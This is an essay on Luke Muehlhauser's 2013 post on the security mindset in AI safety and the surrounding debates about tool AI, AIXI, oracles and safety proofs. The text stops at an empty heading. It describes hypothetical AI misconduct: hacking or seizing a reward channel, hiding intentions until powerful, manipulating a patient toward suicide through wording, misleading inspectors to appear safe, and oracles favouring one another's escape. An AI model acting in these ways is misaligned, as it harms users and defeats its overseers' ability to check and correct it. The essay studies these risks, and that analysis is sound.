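# Luke Muehlhauser's "AI Risk and the Security Mindset" (2013)

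## Security thinking and the Friendly AI debate before 2013

*AI Risk and the Security Mindset* is a blog post of about 400 words that Luke Muehlhauser published in 2013 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was then executive director. MIRI studied how people might build a smarter-than-human AI that does not harm them. Muehlhauser complained that people writing on this subject often seem to ask how a proposed solution will work, when they should ask how it will fail. Computer security professionals ask about failure by habit, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. His one example was a machine that gives only text answers. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and its answer leads the patient to suicide. He wrote that MIRI looked for this habit in researchers it might hire. The post combined a five-year-old idea from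 computer security with an argument about AI that had run through much of 2012.

### Thinking about how things fail

The term "security mindset" comes from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for a general audience. Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (March 2008) opens with the ant farms that Uncle Milton Industries has sold to children since 1956. The box contains no ants, so the buyer writes an address on a card and the company mails them there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone a customer named.

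Schneier had the same reaction to SmartWater, a liquid containing an identifier unique to its owner, which people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He realized he could paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and then call the police. A third example came from a student who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she wondered who else could take a car by learning its owner's last name. Each of these systems works well for honest customers, but is weak where its designer trusted something without checking it.

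Schneier generalized from this that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail, as an attacker or a criminal would. He suspected that this habit is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, so he was watching an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Kohno's students, the car owner among them, posted security reviews of whatever they came across, including smart pill boxes and traffic lights. Schneier's doubt was not very firm, since he ended by writing that anyone can practise the habit by looking at the world as an attacker would.

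Readers disputed the contrast between engineers and security professionals within hours. A commenter, Fred P, objected that good engineers already have to think about every kind of failure, intentional or not. Another, YWo, added that police officers, accountants and intelligence analysts do so too, and that security people were flattering themselves. Pat Cahalan gave the best answer. He wrote that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures: too much sideways force on a building, a flood that changes the soil beneath it, lightning on a power line. Security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. Markm, a test engineer with 17 years in an electronics plant, agreed. He called himself professionally paranoid about equipment that breaks down by itself, but gave little thought to people who might break it deliberately. Cahalan also conceded that accidents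 are often so much more common than malice that it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

Cahalan's distinction seems right, but it leaves unclear who the opponent would be when the habit is applied to AI. Henning Makholm, another commenter, described a version of the habit that needs no opponent. A mathematician guesses that certain conditions guarantee a result, then tries to refute the guess by looking for a case that meets the conditions but breaks the result. If a thorough search finds no such case, the record of the search becomes the first draft of a proof. This is closer to the work MIRI did than the car dealership example is.

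### Would a tool be safer than an agent?

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, was its best-known researcher. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

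In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the institute. He first set out the institute's argument as he understood it. In this argument, a vastly superhuman AI will have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will reshape the world to raise the score. People will be unable to stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so a function chosen without great care will produce a disaster. A utility function is "Friendly" if it reasonably fits what humans want, and a Friendly AI is an AI with such a function.

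Karnofsky doubted that anybody could do this. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked it, he thought that switching the machine on would carry a more than 90% chance of catastrophe. To explain why, he quoted a comment by the cryptographer Wei Dai that already compared AI safety with security. Dai observed that cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure and later discover an error in the proof, or find that its formal definition of "secure" missed something. Dai expected proofs of AI safety to be harder still, without decades to refine them. Karnofsky thought that even this understated the risk.

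Karnofsky proposed an alternative that he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. He said that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that programmers can leave out the acting because they can nearly always separate it from the calculating, and that a tool would also let them test ideas for a safe agent before they built one.

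Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from an "oracle AI", a machine built only to answer questions. In the discussions he had seen, people pictured an oracle as an agent locked in a box, or as an agent whose carefully designed goal was to be helpful. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goal that deception could serve. It might misread a question and rank a bad answer first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive. Some people had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and report that more data would help.

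Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky later that year. He left open whether a tool might prove the better design, but denied that choosing one would avoid the hard part of the work. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky counted four components in the sketch that nobody knew how to build. The program has to determine what the user wants, model the world, search a space of plans far too large to list, and explain its choice. The last may be the hardest, though it sounds the easiest. If the program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people cannot check that the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers require an explanation that the user can follow, they have to state that requirement formally, as something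 like "choose the message that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts", and the program would then be searching for ways to change the user's mind. Here Yudkowsky introduced the example of the patient, which Muehlhauser later reused.

He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, all without human approval, because approval takes time and often adds nothing. Each man was partly right. Answering questions proved separable from acting on the answers, as Karnofsky expected, but developers have since connected question-answering language models to programs that act on what the models produce.

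### AIXI and its reward channel

Yudkowsky argued more broadly that judging such designs requires specialised skill. He described a "Friendly AI programmer" as someone who can look at a piece of mathematics and see what would happen in the real world if a machine ran it. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Such a programmer reads the equations, not just the English around them, and notices that this AI would try to take control of its own reward channel.

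The reasoning requires only an outline of AIXI, the model Hutter (2007) sets out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Over a lifetime of m cycles, the agent follows the policy with the largest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ. If the agent were given the probabilities that govern its environment, it could calculate that policy. AIXI is not given them, so Hutter substituted a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The longer the shortest program that produces an environment, the less weight that environment gets. The weights change as observations and rewards arrive. No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture is uncomputable; Hutter offered it as a definition of ideal intelligence.

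The total that AIXI maximizes includes only the reward numbers it receives, not what the programmers hoped those numbers would represent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the consequence with a button that the programmers press whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI can get the button pressed by working out what they want, but seizing the button works better.

A formal version of the argument existed before Yudkowsky's reply. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that an agent can use to rewrite its own observations, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their reasoning. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists. With the box, the agent would collect the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, so trying to use it is worth at least p. Without the box, the agent would average some lower reward r, so declining to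 use it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent therefore does better by trying the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it averages 0.8 without the box, the threshold is about 83%, and exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1. The result depends on the agent's goal, and Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to seek knowledge would not consistently choose the box.

Accounts differ on how much of this Hutter accepted. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realise, in discussion with the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button. Hutter denied saying so and called these mainly open questions. In print he had accepted only part of the argument, writing that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so, much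 as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking the signal was unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

That reassurance looks weak. An agent that must survive to enjoy a hacked reward has a reason to secure its survival first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would want lasting control of its electricity and spare parts, and would hide its intentions until it had enough power to take that control. Hutter himself later co-wrote a more general argument, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which points out that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can explain every reward in two ways. Either the state of the world pleased its makers, or the sending of the reward was itself the goal. No observation can refute the second explanation, and an agent that acts on it has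 an incentive to interfere with how rewards are sent.

Yudkowsky's reading of the equations has held up fairly well, though the failure depends on how the designer arranges the feedback. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that tries to get high output from a reward-issuing box has an incentive to hack it. If the designer instead has the box itself score the expected outcome of each plan, a plan to hack the box scores badly.

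Yudkowsky's second criticism of AIXI was that it places the agent outside its environment, so the agent might drop an anvil on its own head without understanding that this would end its calculations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agreed that AIXI relates to its world as a player does to a video game. They examined the most direct repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as products of the same rules that generate its inputs. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some worst-case sequences of actions, the repaired agent cannot learn even a world that just copies each action back to it. They also proved that a standard adjustment to the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. It is still unknown whether the agent's own choices would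 ever produce one of the worst-case sequences.

### Security in place of Friendliness

Some people with a background in security concluded, more radically, that computer security should replace Friendly AI research. Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) takes this proposal from Nick Szabo, who, like Dai, had worked on early ideas for digital money. Szabo dismissed talk of an AI's "goals" as hopelessly vague. He argued that if programmers could make computers as secure against malicious software as the best ciphers are against codebreakers, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter.

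Dai had once believed something like this. He began Crypto++, a widely used free library of cryptographic code, shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, partly in the hope of defending people against something like the book's hostile superintelligence. By 2012 he had given up the idea for two reasons. First, attackers have the economic advantage outside cryptography, and even dedicated security programs such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had shipped with vulnerabilities. Second, a hostile AI could use a persuasive but wrong philosophical argument to talk someone inside an impregnable fortress into adopting its goals. It would be odd to call that person secure, even though nobody has broken in. Explaining what went wrong requires an account of the person's goals, which makes a complete theory of security roughly as hard as Friendliness.

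Szabo moderated his position in the comments, calling security one of the two most important things to study. The other was law, which generations of clever people have tested against real agents with conflicting values. Another commenter doubted that law would bind something stronger than its enforcers, and thought civilian control of the military was a better comparison. Szabo did not really answer the fortress example. Dai's second reason also shows how far his use of security differs from Muehlhauser's a year later. Szabo wanted to use the field's defences and Dai concluded that they would not hold, while Muehlhauser asked only for its habit of looking for weaknesses.

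People around MIRI had practised the security mindset for years without using the name. Bill Hibbard's mailing-list message of June 2006 records an exchange in which Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's plan to make AI safe through supervised learning and reinforcement. Yudkowsky cited a problem he considered general to both methods, and complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some other algorithm that avoided it in an unspecified way. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Six years later, in his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that most designers whose plans he criticised told him they had of course meant something else. He had stopped trying to convince them, and offered to show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong.

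## The 2013 post and its argument

MIRI's blog archive dates the post to 31 July 2013. More than a third of it is a quotation from Schneier's essay, including the shopper who notices how to shoplift, the voter who wonders how to vote twice, SmartWater, and the contrast with ordinary engineering. Muehlhauser wanted to recommend the security mindset, and his excerpt leaves out two remarks in which Schneier presents it as close to a compulsion, something security professionals cannot help.

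Muehlhauser's own complaint, which takes one sentence, is that people writing about "machine ethics", "AGI ethics" and "AGI safety" often ask how a solution will work and not how it will fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means software that could pursue goals in almost any domain.) He named no offenders, so a reader cannot tell how common the fault was. Yudkowsky's 2012 answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, offers some support, since it lists people who each thought a different solution obvious. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity. But the list mostly shows that these people disagreed, and it is only weak evidence that they had not looked for flaws in their own ideas.

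### The machine that answers with a prophecy

The proposal Muehlhauser criticised describes an AI that is very good at prediction and only writes answers. When someone states a goal, it gives the answer it predicts will lead to that goal. Viliam Bur, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, had found a way this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies: "You won't. You will die soon, unavoidably. This report is 99.999% reliable." The patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the stated goal because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

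Suppose the machine compares three possible answers. Only the figures in the last row are Bur's; the others are invented to show the comparison.

| Answer shown to the patient | Predicted reaction | Chance that the disease is gone | Cost of the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have the operation." | Has the operation | 90% | $40,000 |
| "Take this generic drug for six months." | Often stops too early | 60% | $200 |
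| "You will die soon, unavoidably." | Commits suicide | 100% | $0 |

The prophecy wins on both counts, so no way of trading success against cost would save the other answers.

Part of the problem is that the machine's goal leaves out the patient's wish to live, and a dead patient has no disease. But a bad goal alone would do little harm here. If the machine scored treatments instead of texts and then displayed the best one, it would display "kill yourself", and the patient would ignore it. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post on Karnofsky's proposal, gives a similar example, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees both plans could easily choose between them.

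The example depends on the machine selecting its answers by their effect on the reader. The patient was supposed to be the safeguard, by judging the advice and deciding whether to take it. But the machine scores each text by what the patient will do after reading it, so the patient's judgement becomes one more thing for the machine to predict and work around. Adding "and the patient survives" to the goal would remove this prophecy but not change how the machine selects its answers. The machine might then give false information about the cheap drug, if a frightened patient is more likely to finish the course.

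Bur had made the general point in his comment. When someone defended tools by saying that they only report plans, he answered that speaking is also an action. If a machine can predict how people react to its words, its search for the most efficient plan becomes a joint search for a plan and a way to report it. His original story was grimmer than the version Muehlhauser quoted. In it, the machine predicts that a patient will die in terrible pain, and the horrified patient botches a suicide attempt and dies in terrible pain, as predicted. Yudkowsky simplified the story for his reply to Karnofsky.

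One reader objected that the answer was wrong by the machine's own standard, since "you won't" is false if death counts as getting rid of the disease. Bur replied that the builders might have asked for answers that are technically correct and, among those, cheap. Yudkowsky also took the example to be about a machine scored on the accuracy of what it tells people, and he thought other scoring rules would fail in other ways. A machine scored on outcomes might say false things that lead people to high-scoring outcomes, and a machine scored on the user's happiness would push people towards drugs. Muehlhauser's post states the problem a little better than the comment it came from, because his machine pursues the stated goal and isn't scored on accuracy, so the reader's objection doesn't apply.

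### Separating the answer from its effect

Another commenter replied that Bur had described an agent, not a tool. The commenter argued that a tool would work out the answer first and handle the presentation separately, and that nobody would get Bur's result without deliberately programming it. But the commenter admitted that the more specific the claims about how tools work, the less confident anyone should be that nearly all powerful AIs would be built that way.

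Karnofsky suggested much the same thing in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply. His tool would calculate a policy, and fixed procedures with no goal of their own would print it and answer questions about its effects. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

Yudkowsky doubted that explaining could be such a mechanical step. A superhuman planner may represent the world in ways unlike ours, and to find words that a person will understand, it may have to predict how the person will interpret them. It also has to select which effects to report. Suppose two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information that people value music may leave this out, and reporting every consequence isn't a solution because the program would never finish.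 Yudkowsky thought a safe planner of this kind was conceivable but hard to build. Karnofsky replied that software developers routinely build usable interfaces to incomprehensible calculations, and gave Google Maps as an example.

Karnofsky's design prevents the prophecy, since nothing in it searches for the wording with the best results. Yudkowsky's objection concerns a different danger, that the patient will approve a plan without hearing the most important fact.

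In a further reply to the worry about prophecies, a commenter suggested that the machine could predict what would happen if it handed over a blank page. It could also make a second forecast that takes its answer into account, and add a warning if the two differ by much. The commenter admitted that a careless question could still get a dangerously literal answer.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had worked on oracle AI for years, developed this idea into a proper design. Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, circulated an early draft, and Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, published the full version. In their "counterfactual" oracle, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. The designers score the answer for accuracy only when this happens, and give it zero otherwise. The expected score of an answer is then

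P(erasure) × (expected accuracy of the answer, given erasure).

The answer does not affect the first factor. An answer that nobody reads cannot drive anyone to suicide, so the machine can raise the second factor only by forecasting well. People usually read the answers, but the answers they read add nothing to the score.

*Oracle paper*, a forum summary of the work, compares the task to a cryptography problem in which Alice wants useful answers from her Oracle but doesn't want it to pass key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. It also describes a second design that limits how much information an answer can carry. A machine that must choose from a list of 16 answers transmits only four bits, which leaves little room for a persuasive prophecy. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the counterfactual design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles,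 sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it did not, and that a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence could serve.

However, the patient would have to ask a different question, because nobody can score advice on curing a disease if the patient never receives it. The patient could ask what a panel of doctors would recommend after studying the case for a month if the machine's answer never arrived. This is safer, but the patient is now requesting a forecast, and some outcomes depend on whether people read the forecast. A machine that ignores its forecast's effect on readers will do badly at predicting a bank run that the forecast would start.

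There are also doubts about building a counterfactual oracle. The scoring has to happen automatically while no person sees the answer, and a participant in a discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how the scoring and containment could be secured against a superintelligence. A comment on the *oracle paper* pointed out that if there are several oracles, and one escapes and releases the rest, each has some reason to favour answers that help this happen, even though its own erased answer can have no effect. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would be blind to every consequence of its predictions, that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce it. Counterfactual oracles help only to the extent that they bring about this blindness.

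So the failure Muehlhauser described does follow from the design he described, but not from every design for an AI that only answers questions. The post would have been stronger with that qualification.

### Three questions for researchers

After the example, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI looked for researchers who ask three questions: how something will fail, why a formalism might not quite capture "what we really care about", and whether they can find a way to break a result. The last two questions have more to do with mathematics than with burglary. They resemble the approach of Henning Makholm's mathematician, who tries to refute a guess before attempting to prove it. They also fit MIRI's work at the time, since Muehlhauser had moved its focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013.

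Muehlhauser ended by cautioning that there is no sense in being infinitely sceptical of results that may help with safety, and that "we must think with probabilities". This is sensible, but he did not explain where the probabilities would come from. He gave no guidance on whether a researcher who has searched for flaws for a month and found none should trust the design or keep looking, and he described no method for building something safe. He quoted Schneier on thinking like "an attacker, an adversary or a criminal", but never argued that an AI resembles one, and in the example nobody wanted to harm the patient. MIRI took up some of these matters over the following year.

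### What a proof leaves out

In October 2013, MIRI announced a new analysis, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, in its *Greetings from the Executive Director*. Muehlhauser opened the analysis with the cryptographer Michael Rabin, who proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system required factoring a number n, which is computationally hard when n is large.

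Rabin's system is an instructive choice because the proof is correct but also shows how to attack the system. The owner multiplies two secret primes to get n, and publishes n. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To decrypt it, the owner uses the primes to find the square root. Suppose somebody else had a method for finding these roots. They could pick a number x, square it in the same way, and use the method to find a root of the result. There are normally four roots, and the result doesn't reveal which one they started from. About half the time, the method will return a root y for which x − y shares exactly one prime with n, and that prime is easy to extract.

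If n = 77 and x = 10, then x squared is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, the difference from 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Anyone who can find roots can therefore factor n, which is what Rabin needed to show. But the owner can find roots, so an attacker who gets the owner to decrypt the made-up message 23 and sees the answer 45 learns the secret primes. The proof covers attackers who have only the public number and the encrypted messages, but not one who can get the owner to decrypt a chosen message.

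An exchange in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky illustrates Muehlhauser's question about whether a formalism captures what people care about. A commenter had listed other ways for proven encryption to fail. For example, the machine's random numbers may be poor, or its running time and heat output may reveal the key. Yudkowsky agreed that a proof could not guarantee safety. He thought that most of the difficulty was in choosing the right thing to prove, and that most goals that sound reasonable at first would still lead an AI to kill people even if somebody proved the goals stable.

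An August 2014 post by MIRI on safety engineering for AGI set out this division of labour more clearly. "Verification" work aims to increase confidence that a system matches its specification, and "requirements" work aims to determine what the specification should contain. The machine in Bur's example would pass verification, because it did exactly what its specification required. MIRI worked mostly on requirements, partly because far fewer people were doing so. The post treated formal proofs as "especially strong probabilistic evidence", which makes Muehlhauser's advice about probabilities somewhat more concrete but still doesn't provide a rule for when to stop doubting.

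### Finding failures in advance

Engineers usually discover how a system fails by testing it. On 27 October 2013, according to MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They spent part of the meeting discussing whether testing would be enough for AI. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky accepts statistical guarantees, but only for exactly what they cover. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents do not change, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. But a first attempt in the real world after 10,000 successes in simulation is not a draw from the same barrel. He expected superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could vary beforehand, and doubted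 that testing could justify even 90% confidence.

Steinhardt found this too gloomy. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before, with no checks on its own robustness, would barely function, let alone be safe. He pointed to the human brain, which doesn't leave decisions to any one small part and keeps working when part of it is damaged. Yudkowsky answered that brains do go wrong outside the environment they evolved in, citing high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt replied that they "don't go that haywire".

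Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors. Steinhardt thought Mars was too easy a comparison: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Both wanted a mixture of methods, so they disagreed mainly about how much to rely on testing.

Bur's example helps to show why Yudkowsky worried. A machine that predicts people poorly would never find the fatal prophecy, so tests on an early version would go well, and the prophecy would appear only when the predictions improved. A self-fulfilling prophecy also looks accurate afterwards, so people could not catch it by comparing forecasts with events, as they can with ordinary errors. This weakens one commenter's view, from 2012, that users would probably notice a machine's unreliability long before it became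 so good at manipulation, though that view may hold for ordinary errors.

If testing cannot find such failures, researchers have to look for them by reasoning, perhaps decades before anyone builds the machine. Muehlhauser interviewed Roger Schell to learn whether security researchers had ever managed this. Schell, whom MIRI introduced as a professor at the University of Southern California, had spent his career on computer security. The best precedent from this work was the covert channel, a way for programs to pass information through something never meant to carry it, such as how busy they keep the processor. The August 2014 post notes that researchers studied covert channels successfully decades before anyone saw one used in the wild. Schell also reported a few other successes and gave some reasons why such long-term work is rare. We cannot tell from a handful of successes how often early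 work is wasted, and MIRI claimed only that nobody should rule it out before trying.

The same post came closer than Muehlhauser's to explaining why an AI might behave like an adversary. An AI that models its surroundings will also model its programmers, and it can choose actions for their effect on what the programmers believe. If passing a safety inspection serves its goal, it may choose behaviour that makes it look safer than it is. It can do this without malice, simply because its planning process selects actions that further the goal, including ones that work by giving somebody a mistaken belief. The inspector is then in the position of Bur's patient, and a simple rule against lying would not be much protection. An AI told "don't communicate information you believe to be false" can still mislead its programmers by leaving things out or being too literal.

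MIRI admitted that such lists might miss the biggest risks, which it suggested could come from kinds of failure so counterintuitive that programmers would never think of them. It wanted basic theory about intelligent agents because people who ask how a machine will fail can only answer with failures they can imagine.

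## How Yudkowsky developed the idea, 2015 to 2017

Muehlhauser never argued that an AI would resemble an attacker. Yudkowsky supplied the argument in *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website where he and others explained mathematics and AI safety. LessWrong now hosts a copy and dates the last edit to 4 August 2017. He probably began the article in 2015, because Arbital seems to have numbered its pages in the order they were created, and the article has a lower number than a comment he posted there on 31 December 2015 (Yudkowsky 2015).

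### Why an optimizer resembles an attacker

The article offers three reasons to start from "How does this break?" First, most earlier safety proposals turned out to be incomplete, so the next one probably will too. Second, nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI, whereas engineers have built many bridges. Third, and most important, anyone who predicts that an AI will behave well because it maximizes some quantity is claiming that nothing else the AI could do would score higher, and a powerful AI will search for something that does.

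Jürgen Schmidhuber made such a claim when he suggested that an AI that tried to improve the compression of its sensory data would do science and create art. Science and art do help with compression. A law of motion, for example, can replace a long table of planetary positions. But the AI could improve compression far more by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros. The encrypted stream looks random, so the AI can't compress it until the device reveals the key. It can then compress the whole record to almost nothing.

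Yudkowsky also described the difference between engineering and security in terms of logic. An engineer needs one design that works, while a security designer needs one that withstands every attack, including attacks nobody has tried yet. He called the comparison metaphorical, which is fair because a bridge also has to survive every load, although engineers can usually list the loads.

In the article's longest example, a builder protects a dangerous machine with a 20-character password. He proves that the program can only answer "Yep" or "Nope", and locks the computer in a fortress. The program checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. The builder's proof is correct but doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer, so an attacker who measures the delays can find the characters one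 by one. If the password contains only the 26 letters, this takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, though network noise means the attacker must repeat each one many times. Blind guessing might take 2 × 10²⁸ guesses.

Yudkowsky thought the analogy was limited because security professionals take their opponents as given, while AI designers decide what their machine will try to do. If the designers succeed, there is no opponent. The Arbital article therefore treats building an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone as the first line of defense, and any barrier between the AI and people as a backup. Yudkowsky doubted that people could ever secure a system against a superintelligence the way they can, with great effort, secure one against a government. He proposed asking whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he considered the design wrong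 even while the AI was too weak to do harm, because its programmers were devoting resources to a search that they hoped would fail.

A commenter thought the article conflated two worries. An AI built to maximize X may do so in a way its designers hate, as in Schmidhuber's case, or training may produce an AI that pursues another goal, Y, which happened to coincide with X during training. The commenter found precautions against the first problem easy to defend, but thought the article had not shown why the second was like a security problem. The commenter also questioned whether the precautions' benefits outweighed their drawbacks. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures with other aims, and that an advanced AI pursuing Y might deliberately pass itself off as pursuing X. His reply explains why inspecting such an AI would resemble security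 work, but not how often training would produce one.

### Hiding a password file or making it useless

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account in two fictional dialogues in November 2017. One of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), is a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky. Amber asks why keeping intruders out should be any harder than preventing crashes, since programmers want to do both.

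Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If a googol of them (10¹⁰⁰) make the program misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being bad. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would receive about 10²⁷ in 30 billion years and would almost certainly never fail. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly, however rare such inputs are.

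Amber concludes that the problem is an adversary who may be smarter than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states that chance would never reach. This explanation covers an AI that means no harm, which had no obvious place in Pat Cahalan's distinction between accidents and intelligent opponents.

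Coral then divides the security mindset in two. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Someone with ordinary paranoia worries that an intruder will read the file of users' passwords, and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file as well. But the computer needs the key to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine.

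She could hide more keys, and Coral asks why not seven. An intruder's chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million if the chance of finding each were 10% and independent of the others. The chances aren't independent, because a single bug that lets the intruder read the whole disk exposes every key, and each new piece of hiding code could introduce such a bug.

The better solution is to stop storing passwords. A one-way hash function turns a password into a string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The computer stores only the string, applies the same function to whatever the user types, and compares the results. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the login page will accept. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function has a hidden weakness, but the system no longer depends on that protection. This second skill consists of looking for assumptions the designer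 can do without. Amber proposes calling it "deep security", and Coral accepts the term without much enthusiasm.

Adding complications can even make things worse. The Arbital article's example is the Enigma cipher machine, whose German makers added a "reflector" that sent each letter back through the wheels. This doubled the number of scrambling steps, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

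### Writing down the safety story

Coral uses "safety story" for the reasoning that makes someone believe a system is secure, and recommends writing that reasoning down as plain facts. She replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only expresses confidence that the attacker will fail, with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses depends on three more claims: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

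The arithmetic is correct. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections making one guess a second would make about 8 × 10¹¹ guesses. Fifty bits correspond to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, equally likely passwords. The attacker's chance of guessing a given password is therefore about 1 in 1,450, which may be acceptable for a discussion forum but too high for a bank.

However, a former security consultant, commenting as daozaich, pointed out that a thief who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computers, where no login page slows him down. At a billion guesses a second, for example, he would get through every 50-bit password in 13 days. The story leaves this out, even though Coral recommended hashing so that the system would survive the theft of the file. Her claim about entropy is also hard to check, because entropy depends on how the user chose the password, and the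 server receives only the password itself. Readers can find these gaps because she stated her claims exactly, which is a point in favor of the method.

Daozaich also extended her reasoning. Even a server that stores only hashes normally receives the password itself at each login, and may leak it from memory. The user's browser could instead turn the password into a pair of cryptographic keys and give the server only the public one, so that the server never handles the password.

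Yudkowsky stepped out of the dialogue to apply the idea to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to improve very fast while running overnight. He answered that the programmers should build the system to stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for approval. Then they wouldn't have to guess its speed, because it would make no difference whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. Similarly, an operator should approve each new method before the AI uses it, rather than rely on pressing a stop button in time. These designs don't depend on how fast the AI improves, but they do assume that the system can correctly recognize its own improvement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a system might fail for such a reason, but he considered this better than a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

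Yudkowsky also attempted a safety story for a neural network, in which training would reach only a certain region of the possible networks, and no network in that region would work out how to kill the programmers. He admitted that this claim still needed to be reduced to plainer facts. He had no way to describe the region that was comparable to counting 50-bit passwords.

### Failures that look harmless

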